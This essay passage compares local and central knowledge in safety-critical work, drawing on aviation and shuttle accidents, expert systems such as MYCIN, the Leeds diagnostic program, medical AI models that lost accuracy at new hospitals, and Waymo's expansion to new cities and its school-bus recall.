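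Some aviation rules protect people only because everyone follows the same one. Airliners carry equipment that detects another aircraft on a collision course and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. Over Überlingen in southern Germany in 2002, an air traffic controller told a crew to descend while their equipment was telling them to climb. They obeyed the controller and descended, as did the other crew, who were following their own equipment. The collision killed 71 people. International rules now require pilots to follow the equipment even if a controller contradicts it. A crew's experience is little help here, because their safety depends on what the other crew is about to do.

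Local practice can also be dangerous in itself, as it was at the Texas City refinery. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA and its contractor decided to launch the space shuttle that broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings had failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas escaped. Engineers had found damage to such rings after earlier flights, analysed it and judged the risk acceptable, and each safe return seemed to prove them right. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*. The night before the launch, engineers at the contractor warned that cold weather made the joint unsafe, but they couldn't prove it with figures and their managers overruled them. The engineers' warning was correct, and long experience had misled the organisation as a whole.

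Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) is about an accident in April 1994, when two American fighter pilots shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq and killed 26 people. Over several years, the units in the operation had adapted the written procedures to suit their own work. The helicopter crews, for example, had come to use a different radio frequency and identification code than the fighter pilots used in the area. Snook called this gradual departure from procedure *practical drift*. Each change was convenient for the people who made it and did no visible harm until the two groups met.

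A farmer who plants the wrong crop finds out within a year and can plant something else next time. People who learn this way have good reason to trust their habits. The shuttle engineers had far less reason, because a joint can survive damage many times before it fails. Neither group over Iraq could learn from its own routine what the other was doing. Local experience therefore helps people avoid mistakes that show up quickly where they make them, but it is a poor guide to rare disasters and to dangers that arise between groups.

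### State plans and a single AI model

Several writers have applied Scott's argument to AI. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare large models with markets and bureaucracies, citing both Hayek and Scott. They argue that prices, official categories and models are all useful summaries from which nobody can recover all the original detail. Models tend to be most accurate in situations common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. Much of what matters for safety at a particular site is rare in that data. But Farrell and colleagues think developers could draw on the variety in the data, for instance by having models with different perspectives debate each other.

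In *The slovenly wilderness*, Horning is more hostile. He sees the AI industry as a high-modernist project to replace local knowledge and take control from the people who have it. He quotes the researcher Ali Alkhatib, who argues that algorithmic systems impose their "abridged maps" of the world on people who can't challenge them. Both comparisons are analogies, and neither includes measurements from places that use AI.

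The match with Scott's four conditions is only partial. Training does simplify, and a manager who assumes that a general model knows better than experienced staff is thinking like a high modernist. The authoritarian state is usually missing, since a hospital can cancel its contract, while Tanzanian villagers could not opt out of the state's plan. But the hospital's patients and junior staff may have no say. A workforce that can't safely refuse or report a bad instruction is the closest equivalent to a weak civil society. These last two conditions depend on the organisation that uses the model, so the same model could be fairly safe in a hospital where nurses can overrule it and dangerous in one where they can't.

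Of the problems with these central plans, uniformity applies most clearly to AI. Copies of one model tend to repeat the same mistake wherever the same kind of case comes up, much as a pest can spread through a forest that contains only spruce. Doctors differ in training and habits, so they make different mistakes, and one doctor's mistake may stay within one hospital.

Workarounds can limit the harm from a bad plan, as foot-dragging did in Tanzania, but automation can also remove them. Scott suggested that the more strictly officials insist on a detailed order, the more unofficial practice is needed to keep up the appearance of that order. Horning therefore expects new local knowledge to develop around AI systems, but this can happen only where people still have room to act. If software carries out a procedure from start to finish, an operator can no longer quietly skip a bad step.

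A model can take in a nurse's notes or a photograph of a corroded pipe without anyone first sorting them into categories. This is an advantage over Beckmann's foresters, who had to sort every tree into one of five sizes before they could calculate anything. The model still receives only what somebody recorded, but its users have less need to simplify the site to suit it. They may still do so, for example if a hospital replaces nurses' notes with tick-boxes because these are easier to process. The hospital would then lose the details that didn't fit a box.

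Faults in a model can also be corrected much faster. The foresters needed about a century to see their mistake clearly, and then had to wait decades for new trees. Once somebody notices a fault in a model, the developer may be able to send a corrected version to every site within days, although a faulty update would spread just as fast. But sending every site the same update helps only with faults that the sites share. If staff at the chemical works with the unprotected pipe reported that nobody must close its outlet valve first, the developer could not safely train every copy of the model to follow that rule, because closing the outlet valve first might be the safe thing to do at another works.

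## From interviewing experts to learning from examples, 1965 to 2021

One way to get a site's knowledge into a computer is to ask the people who have it. From the 1960s to the 1980s, researchers did this with *expert systems*, programs that apply rules supplied by a specialist.

### Rules from interviews

In 1965 Edward Feigenbaum and colleagues at Stanford University began work on DENDRAL, a program that inferred a molecule's structure from laboratory measurements. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter in the Stanford group's book on its expert systems, describes how they came to see the advantage of keeping a specialist's knowledge separate from the code that used it. If the chemistry was in a list of rules, someone could correct one rule without rewriting the program.

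The group's best-known system was MYCIN, which recommended treatment for serious infections. Under one of its rules, if an organism was rod-shaped, gram-negative (it lost a standard violet stain) and anaerobic (it grew without oxygen), the program identified it as *Bacteroides* with a weight of 0.6. The weight was an expert's estimate of how strongly the evidence supported that conclusion, so it didn't require counting cases. MYCIN could use other rules to establish whether the conditions held, and it prompted the doctor for anything it couldn't work out.

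Rules like these can include local knowledge. One of MYCIN's meningitis rules took account of exposure to areas where the fungal infection coccidioidomycosis is endemic. A doctor had recognised that geography mattered, and a yes-or-no question was enough to record the patient's exposure.

Yu and colleagues (1979) asked eight outside experts to judge MYCIN's recommendations for ten meningitis cases alongside those of five Stanford specialists, without telling them which were which. The experts found 65% of the program's recommendations acceptable, against 42.5% to 62.5% for the specialists. But MYCIN could begin only after people had made the observations it needed. Its *Bacteroides* rule, for example, could not be applied until a technician had examined a slide through a microscope and decided that the organism was a rod.

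Getting the rules was slow. A *knowledge engineer* interviewed the specialist, wrote down rules, ran the program on a case and returned with its mistakes, which led to more rules. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) listed acquiring experts' knowledge among the field's main technical problems, and this problem became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. *Experience Using EMYCIN*, by Bennett and Engelmore, called the bottleneck "well-known and crucial", since a program could do nothing until somebody had put the specialist's knowledge into a form it could use.

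Stefik and Conway (1982), in *Towards the Principled Engineering of Knowledge*, pointed out that the method assumed that the knowledge already existed and that engineers could find an expert who could put it into words. The second assumption failed for the laser builders Collins studied, who had working lasers but often didn't know what made them work. *Learning Linear Causal Models* adds that for many tasks people want to give to robots, there is no human expert to interview.

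### Why experts could not state their rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought better interviews wouldn't help. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart, an engineer, argued that people rely on rules mainly as beginners. A learner driver changes gear at the speed the instructor gave. With practice, the driver also listens to the engine, and eventually changes gear without thinking. According to the Dreyfuses, experts respond to a new situation by its resemblance to thousands they have met before. They argued that an engineer who presses experts for rules gets the ones they learned as beginners, and that a program built from those rules is competent at best.

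Feigenbaum had run into the same difficulty. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), he and Pamela McCorduck described experts who agreed with a rule when they saw it written down, then added that anyone who had seen enough cases would know it wasn't quite true. Feigenbaum treated the exceptions as more knowledge to collect, while Dreyfus took them as evidence that the expert had never been following rules.

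The Dreyfuses' evidence was thin. They had a chess master, Julio Kaplan, add up numbers at about one a second while playing at five seconds a move, and he still held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that Kaplan wasn't consciously reasoning about each move. It doesn't show that his brain used no rules, and unconscious rules would count as tacit knowledge under Davies's definition. MYCIN's results are also some evidence against the claim that rules from interviews can't take a system beyond competence.

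Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, draws partly on Dreyfus to give a more specific reason why rules fail. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. The best angle for Ding's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he used a moment ago. Cheng calls such variables continuously coupled and argues that no number of if-then rules can capture them.

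This is wrong as a general claim about what people can write down. Astronomers have equations for planets that all pull on each other at once. The weights of a neural network are also a written description, a finite list of numbers that anyone can copy. Cheng's argument could be right only if it concerns rules that a person could read and apply.

Cheng rejects the idea that the obstacle to readable rules is their number, although it looks that way. Cheng names seven variables in Cook Ding's cut, and with ten settings for each, a complete table would need ten million rules, which nobody could write or read. Yet Cheng allows that a thick enough manual could in theory cover every case, and software can manage with far fewer rules by blending those that partly apply. In the 1970s Ebrahim Mamdani and Sedrak Assilian controlled a small steam engine this way, with rules in ordinary terms such as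 "small" and "large", although the engine's heat, pressure and speed all affected one another.

Cheng also offers a proof that no set of readable rules can fully describe a language model. Cheng argues that such rules would amount to an expert system, and that expert systems have historically been weaker than language models. But this record covers only the expert systems that people managed to build, so we can't conclude from it that every possible set of rules would be as weak.

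Coupling also does not explain most of the unwritten knowledge that matters at a site. Rules such as mounting a capacitor upside down, or never closing a certain outlet valve first, involve nothing continuous and take one sentence each to state. But coupling does give engineers a good practical reason to stop writing rules for skills such as butchery and have a computer learn them from examples.

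### Counting cases in Leeds

At the University of Leeds, the surgeon Tim de Dombal had already tried learning from cases. His program, later known as AAPHelp, estimated the cause of sudden abdominal pain. A doctor recorded the patient's history and symptoms on a form, and staff entered them into a computer that, according to Wong, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Déjà vu in healthcare AI*, weighed 4.7 tonnes and could take 20 minutes to respond. For each disease the program calculated:

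P(disease | findings) ∝ P(disease) × P(finding 1 | disease) × P(finding 2 | disease) × …

The first term on the right is how common the disease was among past patients. Each other term is how often patients with that disease had a particular finding, such as pain low on the right side. The program then scaled the results so that the diseases' probabilities added up to one.

De Dombal's team also tried asking experts for these probabilities. Hasman, in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, reports that the program did significantly worse with doctors' estimates than with figures from real patients. So the doctors could diagnose patients but couldn't accurately state the probabilities, which the team could get by counting cases instead.

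In 1971 the team tested the program on 304 patients at Leeds General Infirmary. Its most probable diagnosis was right in 91.8% of cases, against 79.6% for the most senior doctor who saw each patient, even though those doctors had often examined the patient hours later, when the signs were clearer. The program identified 84 of 85 cases of appendicitis, and the senior doctors identified 75. The program outperformed these experienced surgeons even though it multiplied the probabilities of the findings as if they were independent within each disease, a simplification that may be disastrous in butchery.

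### The Leeds program in other hospitals

In 1976 de Dombal's group and researchers at Bispebjerg Hospital in Copenhagen tried the program on Danish patients, and its accuracy fell to 65%. Lea and Jones (2024), quoted in *Algorithms May Not Work on Diverse Populations in All Cultures*, attribute the drop to differences between the patients in Leeds and Copenhagen. Pancreatitis took different forms in the two cities, possibly because of drinking habits. The Leeds data excluded people with urinary stones or infected fallopian tubes, while the Copenhagen patients included them, because patients moved through the two hospitals differently. People also described their pain differently. Lilford, in *A Fascinating and Perceptive Slant on 'Big Data', Machine Learning*, adds differences in age, sex and referral.

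Most of the missing knowledge was therefore absent from the data rather than tacit. Danish doctors could have told de Dombal which patients came to their wards, and their records could have supplied the frequencies. Knowing how Danes talk about pain is closer to what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, but a program could still learn part of it by counting which descriptions went with which disease.

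De Dombal's group responded by pooling more data. By the 1980s the program compared each new patient with 6,000 others from 13 countries. Wong and colleagues report that later international studies with over 15,000 patients found much smaller differences in accuracy between sites. This is evidence for central training. If the pool includes enough kinds of hospital, a new one is more likely to resemble one of them.

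Pooling didn't bring back the accuracy of 1971. Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, studied 16,737 patients at eight British hospitals, and the program's top diagnosis was right in 68.2% of the 5,739 cases they could check. The comparison with Leeds is not quite fair, because junior doctors had collected the information and often left out cases they thought obvious. The doctors' own first diagnoses improved from 45.6% correct to 65.3%. At the hospitals that tested the parts separately, more than half of the improvement came from the paper forms, which got doctors to ask every patient the same questions. The forms alone raised accuracy from 45.7% to 56.7%, and forms with computers raised it to 64.8%.

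Scottish results were worse. Sutton (1989, *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*) tested the program on 6,962 cases at three hospitals and found it right in 48% to 59%, while doctors were right in 65%. Wong and colleagues report that the program's accuracy at another Scottish centre fell from 78% to 55% over 15 years, though the junior doctors' accuracy stayed the same. One of the original researchers recalls that doctors gradually stopped using it for obvious cases. If so, the program received harder cases over time even if the patients arriving at the hospital didn't change, and its later scores understate its accuracy across all patients.

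The program also depended on doctors using words in the same way. De Dombal's team had dropped or redefined questions that doctors interpreted differently, but Hasman reports that the problem returned when the program moved to other hospitals, and could make it dangerous. Because the program couldn't learn what local doctors meant by a term, hospitals had to train them in the Leeds definitions before they could use it properly. Few hospitals kept it. Of seven English health districts that tried such a system in 1987, only two still used it routinely after a year, according to *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (Clyma and Lancaster, 1993).

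Many such tools show the same pattern. Liu, Wyatt and colleagues (2006), in *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain*, analysed 32 studies using the diagnostic odds ratio, a measure of how well a test separates people who have a disease from people who don't. The ratio was about eight times as high in tests at the centre where a tool was built as in tests at independent centres, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from three to fifteen.

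### Copying a skill nobody has stated

In 2014 the economist David Autor named the problem that had slowed expert systems *Polanyi's paradox*. Programmers can automate a task only if they can state its steps, and people can't state the steps of many things they do easily, such as recognising a face. Autor described two ways round this. Engineers can simplify the surroundings until a machine can do the task with simple rules, as they do in a robot warehouse, or they can show a machine many examples and let it find the pattern. He doubted that the second method would soon handle unusual cases, which often matter most.

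Google's network for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina, learned from examples. Gulshan and colleagues (2016) collected about 128,000 photographs of retinas and had a panel of 54 eye doctors grade them without giving reasons. The network began with arbitrary weights. It produced a score for each photograph, and software adjusted every weight slightly to bring the score closer to the doctors' grade. After many repetitions, the network graded new photographs about as well as the doctors, although nobody had programmed it with a description of a damaged blood vessel.

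Researchers usually report such results as an *AUROC*, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The retinal network scored 0.99. AUROC measures only the ranking, so a model with a high AUROC can still give probabilities that are far too high or too low for a particular hospital.

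Networks can also learn things no expert knows. Poplin and colleagues (2018) trained one to tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors had no known way of doing, and it achieved an AUROC of 0.97. The obstacle Polanyi described didn't apply to these networks because they learned from examples rather than explanations.

The image networks of 2018 needed thousands of labelled examples, which made them worse than expert systems for some kinds of local knowledge. An engineer could have added a new rule to MYCIN in an afternoon, but nobody could simply tell an image network a rule like the one about the outlet valve.

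### The X-ray network and the hospital's markers

In 1992 the Dreyfus brothers repeated a story about an army network that seemed to spot tanks hidden among trees but had learned to recognize the weather in each photograph. Nobody has traced the story to a real experiment, but Zech and colleagues documented something very similar in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018).

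Researchers used about 158,000 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on images from one or two of these sources, then tested each network on unseen images from the same sources and from elsewhere. In three of the five comparisons, the network did significantly worse on images from elsewhere. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images scored an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. The Indiana figure is imprecise because only about 1% of the images there showed pneumonia.

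Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time. Part of the evidence was the small metal markers that technicians place in the corners of the images. Such clues helped predict pneumonia because 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed it, against about 1% of those from NIH. Ranking the combined images by hospital alone would have scored 0.861. When the researchers widened the gap in pneumonia rates between hospitals, their networks relied more on the hospital and did worse on outside images.

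The network had learned local knowledge that was useless in Indiana. The knowledge it lacked was hardly tacit, since any radiologist could have explained that a metal marker isn't a symptom. That knowledge was absent from the data because nothing in the training images separated the hospital from the disease. Adding a second hospital created the shortcut. Pooling data therefore doesn't guarantee the benefit de Dombal got from it, and a test on randomly chosen images from the same pool won't reveal the fault. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a 2026 review, makes the same point about studies that combine several hospitals' data before splitting it.

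That review also shows that a good overall score can hide a dangerous drop in detection. A network for detecting pancreatic cancer scored above 0.99 on two sets of Taiwanese patients and 0.920 on American ones, but the share of tumours smaller than two centimetres that it found fell from 92.1% to 63.1%.

Some models do perform well at a new site. In *A study of the transferability of influenza case detection systems*, two large American health systems each ran the other's program unchanged. One program's AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.87, but the other's fell only from 0.95 to 0.94, and it did about as well at the new site as the program built there. A developer can't know whether a model will fail at a new site without testing it there.

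### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

A different problem arose when clinics in Thailand began using Google's retinal network. Nurses there already photographed the eyes of people with diabetes and sent the images to a specialist, who could take up to ten weeks to answer. The network could answer in minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede and colleagues (2020) watched and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics as they began to use it.

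Good photographs require a dark room, so that the pupils open wide. Only two of the clinics had a dedicated screening room that staff could darken. The developers had designed the system to reject unclear images rather than risk a wrong grade, and in the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%). Nurses were frustrated when it turned down photographs they thought were readable. Slow internet connections also held up the queue.

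When the system rejected an image, the nurse was supposed to refer the patient to an eye specialist, often at a distant hospital. Some patients would lose a day's work for the trip, even though their eyes might be healthy, so some nurses discouraged patients from taking part in the study. A system that stops when it is unsure is usually safer than one that guesses, but here stopping burdened patients and may have led some to go without the quick result. The team later changed the procedure so that specialists reviewed unclear images before anyone had to travel.

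The failures came from missing knowledge of the clinics rather than from the network's medical skill. In a later trial at nine Thai sites, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) found that the network correctly classified about 95% of patients. The nurses could describe nearly all of the missing knowledge, such as which rooms were bright, how far away the hospital was and who couldn't afford the trip. In Collins's terms this was relational knowledge, and it was absent from the training data. A nurse's sense of which patients would give up after a referral may be harder to put into words. A few days in the clinics supplied this knowledge, which could not have come from more retinal photographs.

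### Epic's sepsis model in Michigan

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, an American company that sells patient-record software, offered hospitals a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic had developed it using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals used the model, although there was little independent evidence about its accuracy.

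Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's sepsis model on records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital over about ten months. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents. At the alert setting the hospital used, the model would have flagged 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model flagged just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not promptly given antibiotics, or 7% of all patients with sepsis.

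Part of the gap comes from how researchers measure performance. Wong and colleagues based the AUROC of 0.63 on each patient's highest score at any time before sepsis began. When they instead tested whether sepsis followed each score within a fixed period of 4 to 24 hours, the AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.76. Under either measure, the hospital would have had to deal with the same alerts, and most patients with sepsis would not have triggered one.

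The Michigan study can't show how much of the failure came from moving the model to a new hospital, because nobody retrained it on Michigan's patients to compare. Epic had also defined sepsis using billing codes, which partly reflect how a hospital's clerks classify illness, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. A model trained on such codes can learn the clerks' coding habits along with the signs of disease. Most of the missing information about Michigan's patients was measurable, and much of it was already in the hospital's records.

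Tacit knowledge may also have been involved. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before the vital signs show it. This appears in the records only when the nurse calls a doctor or somebody orders a test, and by then an alert adds little. A model trained on those records can therefore seem skilled because it detects signs that staff were already suspicious. The Michigan figures don't show how often this happened, but the model caught few of the cases that staff had missed, which is consistent with this explanation.

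Epic objected that the study had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and later released a version that hospitals could train on their own patients' data. If tuning was essential, however, hospitals could learn little from the accuracy figures in Epic's documents about how well the model would work without it.

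## Driverless cars from mapped streets to many cities, 2009 to 2026

Developers of driverless cars were more careful than the hospitals that adopted Epic's sepsis model, and surveyed a city street by street before they let a car drive there alone. Google's self-driving car project began in 2009 and later became Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo opened a public driverless taxi service in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo develops the cars' software centrally, so each new city tests whether a system trained mostly elsewhere can drive safely there.

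### A map of every street

An ordinary navigation map shows how roads connect. A driverless car's map also shows the position of each lane, kerb, stop line and crossing to within centimetres, along with the speed limit and which traffic signal applies to which lane. Waymo's staff make these maps by driving through every street in cars fitted with *lidar*, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Software joins the scans into a three-dimensional model and removes temporary objects, such as pedestrians and other cars. People and software then label the features that matter for driving.

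The car has to know where it is on this map. Satellite navigation can be wrong by several metres between tall buildings, enough to put the car in the wrong lane. In 2007 Jesse Levinson, Michael Montemerlo and Sebastian Thrun of Stanford University demonstrated a more accurate method. They first mapped how strongly each patch of road reflected infrared laser light, which distinguishes paint from asphalt. As the car drove, its motion sensors gave a rough estimate of its position. Software compared the latest scan with the map at many possible positions near that estimate and kept the ones that matched best. This located the car to within about 10 centimetres. Thrun later led Google's project.

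Once the car has its position, the map also helps the software interpret what the sensors detect. The software can look for a red light where the map places the signal, and can plan to stop at a line hidden behind a lorry.

Roads change, so Waymo's cars keep comparing their scans with the map. If a crew has repainted the lanes, the first car to pass has to rely on its sensors. It reports the difference to the company, which updates the map for the rest of the fleet, sometimes after a person has checked the change.

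Most of the knowledge in these maps is local and explicit. Few people had a use for a list of stop lines before, but a taxi fleet makes one worth compiling because a single survey serves every ride in the city. The map also records each kerb and signal separately, unlike the statistical totals Hayek objected to.

### What a survey of the streets leaves out

In Pittsburgh, when a light turns green, the first driver waiting to turn left often goes ahead of the oncoming traffic, and the oncoming drivers let it happen even though they legally have priority. A survey of lanes and signals wouldn't reveal this "Pittsburgh left", but recordings of the city's traffic would. A network trained on such recordings could learn to expect the early turn without anyone explaining it. The car wouldn't have to copy the habit to be safe, as long as it was ready for other drivers to do it.

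A street outside a school has the same kerbs and signs on a Sunday morning as on a Tuesday afternoon, when parents double-park and children step out between the cars. The developer could add the school's timetable to the map, but the timetable would be wrong on a day when the school closed early because the heating had failed. The crossing guard and every parent would know about the early closure.

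A road closure that began an hour ago is harder still to map in advance. The crew that put out the cones could describe it in a sentence, so the knowledge is explicit, but the closure won't be on the map unless somebody tells the operator. Fox News points out that freeways are normally predictable and construction zones are not, so a car has to cope when its map no longer matches the road.

### Driving with less of a map

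Detailed maps are expensive to make and keep current. People can drive in unfamiliar towns with a simple navigation app, and some companies think a good enough artificial driver should be able to do the same. Tesla relies on cameras and a neural network trained on video from its customers' cars. Wayve, a British company, trains a network to turn camera images and an ordinary navigation route into driving decisions.

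In 2025 Wayve reported that its system, trained mostly in Britain, needed about 500 hours of American driving data, collected over eight weeks, to perform about as well in the United States as in Britain. The system had to adjust to driving on the right, four-way stops and turning right at a red light. A driving manual explains these differences in a page or two, but the system learned them from examples. When Wayve then expanded to Germany, the system's initial performance was better than it had been in the United States.

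This is encouraging evidence that a general model can learn the driving habits of a new place from little data. But a person sat at the wheel ready to take over, and Wayve's performance in Britain, which it used as the baseline, also depended on such a person. At an average of 20 miles an hour, 500 hours is only 10,000 miles, which is plenty for learning which side of the road to use but far too little to meet many of the rare situations in which people get hurt.

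Tesla's first robotaxi service suggests that driverless cars without a detailed map still need local limits. When the company launched the service in Austin in June 2025, it kept the cars to one part of the city, with an employee in the front passenger seat. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had said that the cars would avoid junctions the company wasn't confident they could handle.

Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies cameras and software to carmakers, has a third approach. Customers' cars send it a summary of each road they travel, about 10 kilobytes per kilometre, and its software combines the summaries into a map. Because the data comes from ordinary drivers, the map can include unwritten local practices, such as their usual speed round a bend or the place where they creep forward to see past a hedge. Mobileye collects these without interviewing anyone. Like the logs at the chemical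 works, the map shows what people do but not why, so it can't be used to tell a sensible habit from a dangerous one.

A model can also fail in a new place because of a difference that few drivers would think to mention. In *Train in Germany, Test in the USA* (2020), Yan Wang and colleagues trained networks to locate cars in lidar scans from one area and tested them on scans from others. Accuracy fell sharply, mainly because American cars are bigger than German ones, so the networks misjudged where the cars began and ended. Adjusting for the average size of local cars recovered much of the lost accuracy. As with the Leeds program in Copenhagen, the missing knowledge was easy to measure, since sales figures would supply the average. But the study tested only whether networks could find cars, and knowing the average size of local cars doesn't help a system predict who will give way to whom.

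### Entering a new city

After mapping a city, Waymo sends out self-driving cars with a trained specialist in the driver's seat. Engineers compare the cars' performance with results from cities where the service is established and look for anything unusual about the new city. If they find a weakness, they can train the shared software further, which also changes how cars drive elsewhere. Waymo has said it finds fewer local peculiarities with each city. Waymo then removes the specialist, usually carries its own employees for a while, and finally opens the service to the public. The system also undergoes a formal safety review before deployment on public roads, according to Waymo (2026).

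| What a car needs in a new city | How Waymo supplies it |
|---|---|
| Positions of lanes, kerbs and signals | A survey, which the fleet then keeps up to date |
| Ordinary driving skill | The shared software, tested locally with a specialist on board |
| Readiness for unusual local driving habits | Further training of the shared software, if testing shows a weakness |
| Allowance for floods and planned closures | Map changes and limits on where and when cars may drive |
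| Help with a confusing scene | Remote staff who answer the car's questions |

The last stages before a service opens in a city can be quick. Holt (2026), in *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*, reported on 8 July that Waymo would remove the human supervisors from its cars in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. Aere (2026), in *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch*, reported that San Diego's final approval came in August. The service opened in San Diego, Tampa and Denver on 1 September, bringing Waymo to 13 metropolitan areas by the count of Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*.

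When a driverless car's software can't settle a question, such as whether cones ahead close the whole street, it sends the question and live images to a remote worker, who answers or suggests a path. The car still drives itself and can reject the suggestion. Waymo told the US Senate in February 2026 that some of these staff work in the Philippines. Someone there can't know an American city as its taxi drivers do, so remote staff mostly contribute general human judgment about an image. They can also help only when the software detects that it needs help, which AI agents often fail to do.

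Limits on the operating domain can keep a car away from hazards its software might not detect. For example, a rule that keeps cars off a road during a storm works even if the software would have misjudged the water. But choosing which roads to restrict often requires local knowledge.

### Fewer injuries in five areas

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, all in five areas. It found that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas. These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

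| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

The human benchmark is more than three times as high in the worst area as in the best, but Waymo's rate varies much less, from 0.52 to 0.86. If its cars lacked vital knowledge of one of these cities, we would expect that city to stand out, and none does by much. This is the best evidence so far that a centrally developed driver can move between cities without becoming much more dangerous.

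The company produced these figures itself, but independent researchers found something similar. IIHS studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and removed incidents too minor for a person to report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of the remaining crashes per mile than human drivers did, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

The two analyses disagree about San Francisco, where IIHS found a reduction of only 35%. IIHS included crashes without injuries and compared the cars with human driving across the same locations as a whole. Waymo weights its human figures towards the parts of a city where its cars drive most, which raises the benchmark if those parts are more dangerous. In Austin, IIHS found 4% more crashes than among human drivers, though the sample was small. The overall benefit looks solid, but its size in any one city depends a good deal on the method.

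Most human drivers know their area far better than a newly arrived Waymo car does, yet they crash more. IIHS president David Harkey noted that people can be impaired, drowsy or inattentive. Knowing a junction well does little to help a driver who is looking at a phone. Constant attention seems to matter more than tacit knowledge of the place for avoiding the kinds of crash that most often injure people.

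The breakdown by type of crash fits this. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with an expected 404, a reduction of 96%. They had 88 rear-end crashes, compared with an expected 169, a reduction of only 48%. These include crashes in which another driver hit a Waymo from behind. Some of those drivers may not have expected the Waymo to brake when it did, which would mean it didn't share other drivers' habits, but the totals don't show how often this happened.

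These results come from software, maps, remote staff and operating limits combined, so they don't show what the trained networks could do alone. The human benchmark also leaves out freeways. Crash rates don't include incidents such as a car blocking a fire engine or passing a school bus without hitting anyone. In *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, Maxwell (2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found the cars had disrupted emergency responses and had close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

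### School buses, dark signals and closed lanes

Waymo's problems attracted more attention as its cars spread. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars in 15 US cities meeting situations that they "have no script to handle". If a competent driver from another state would have avoided the same mistake on their first day in town, the car probably lacked general competence rather than local knowledge.

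School buses are the clearest case. American drivers have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm to let children on or off. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. The school district in Austin reported 19 incidents to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

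The cause was a software release, not anything specific to Austin. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The company had designed the cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The release, dated 20 August 2025, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, some cars wrongly calculated that they were blocking the school bus and moved off to let it pass. Waymo had sent the release to cars throughout the fleet by mid-September, and police issued 12 citations over the next two months.

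A driver visiting from any state would have stayed stopped, so this was a failure of general competence, and a central update had spread it to every city. But local people helped expose it. NHTSA opened its investigation after a media report about a single bus, and Austin's school staff supplied their own records. In December 2025 the district also brought buses to a car park so that Waymo could record their lights and stop arms. This was the active cooperation that Hayek thought an outside decision-maker would need, but it wasn't enough. Waymo had installed its correction by 17 November 2025, yet most of the violations NHTSA is now examining happened after that, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

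On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to much of San Francisco, including its traffic signals. Many Waymo cars stopped at dark junctions and blocked traffic. According to the company, its software already treated a dead signal as a four-way stop, as California generally requires, and its cars passed through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the replies were delayed, and the cars waited in the road.

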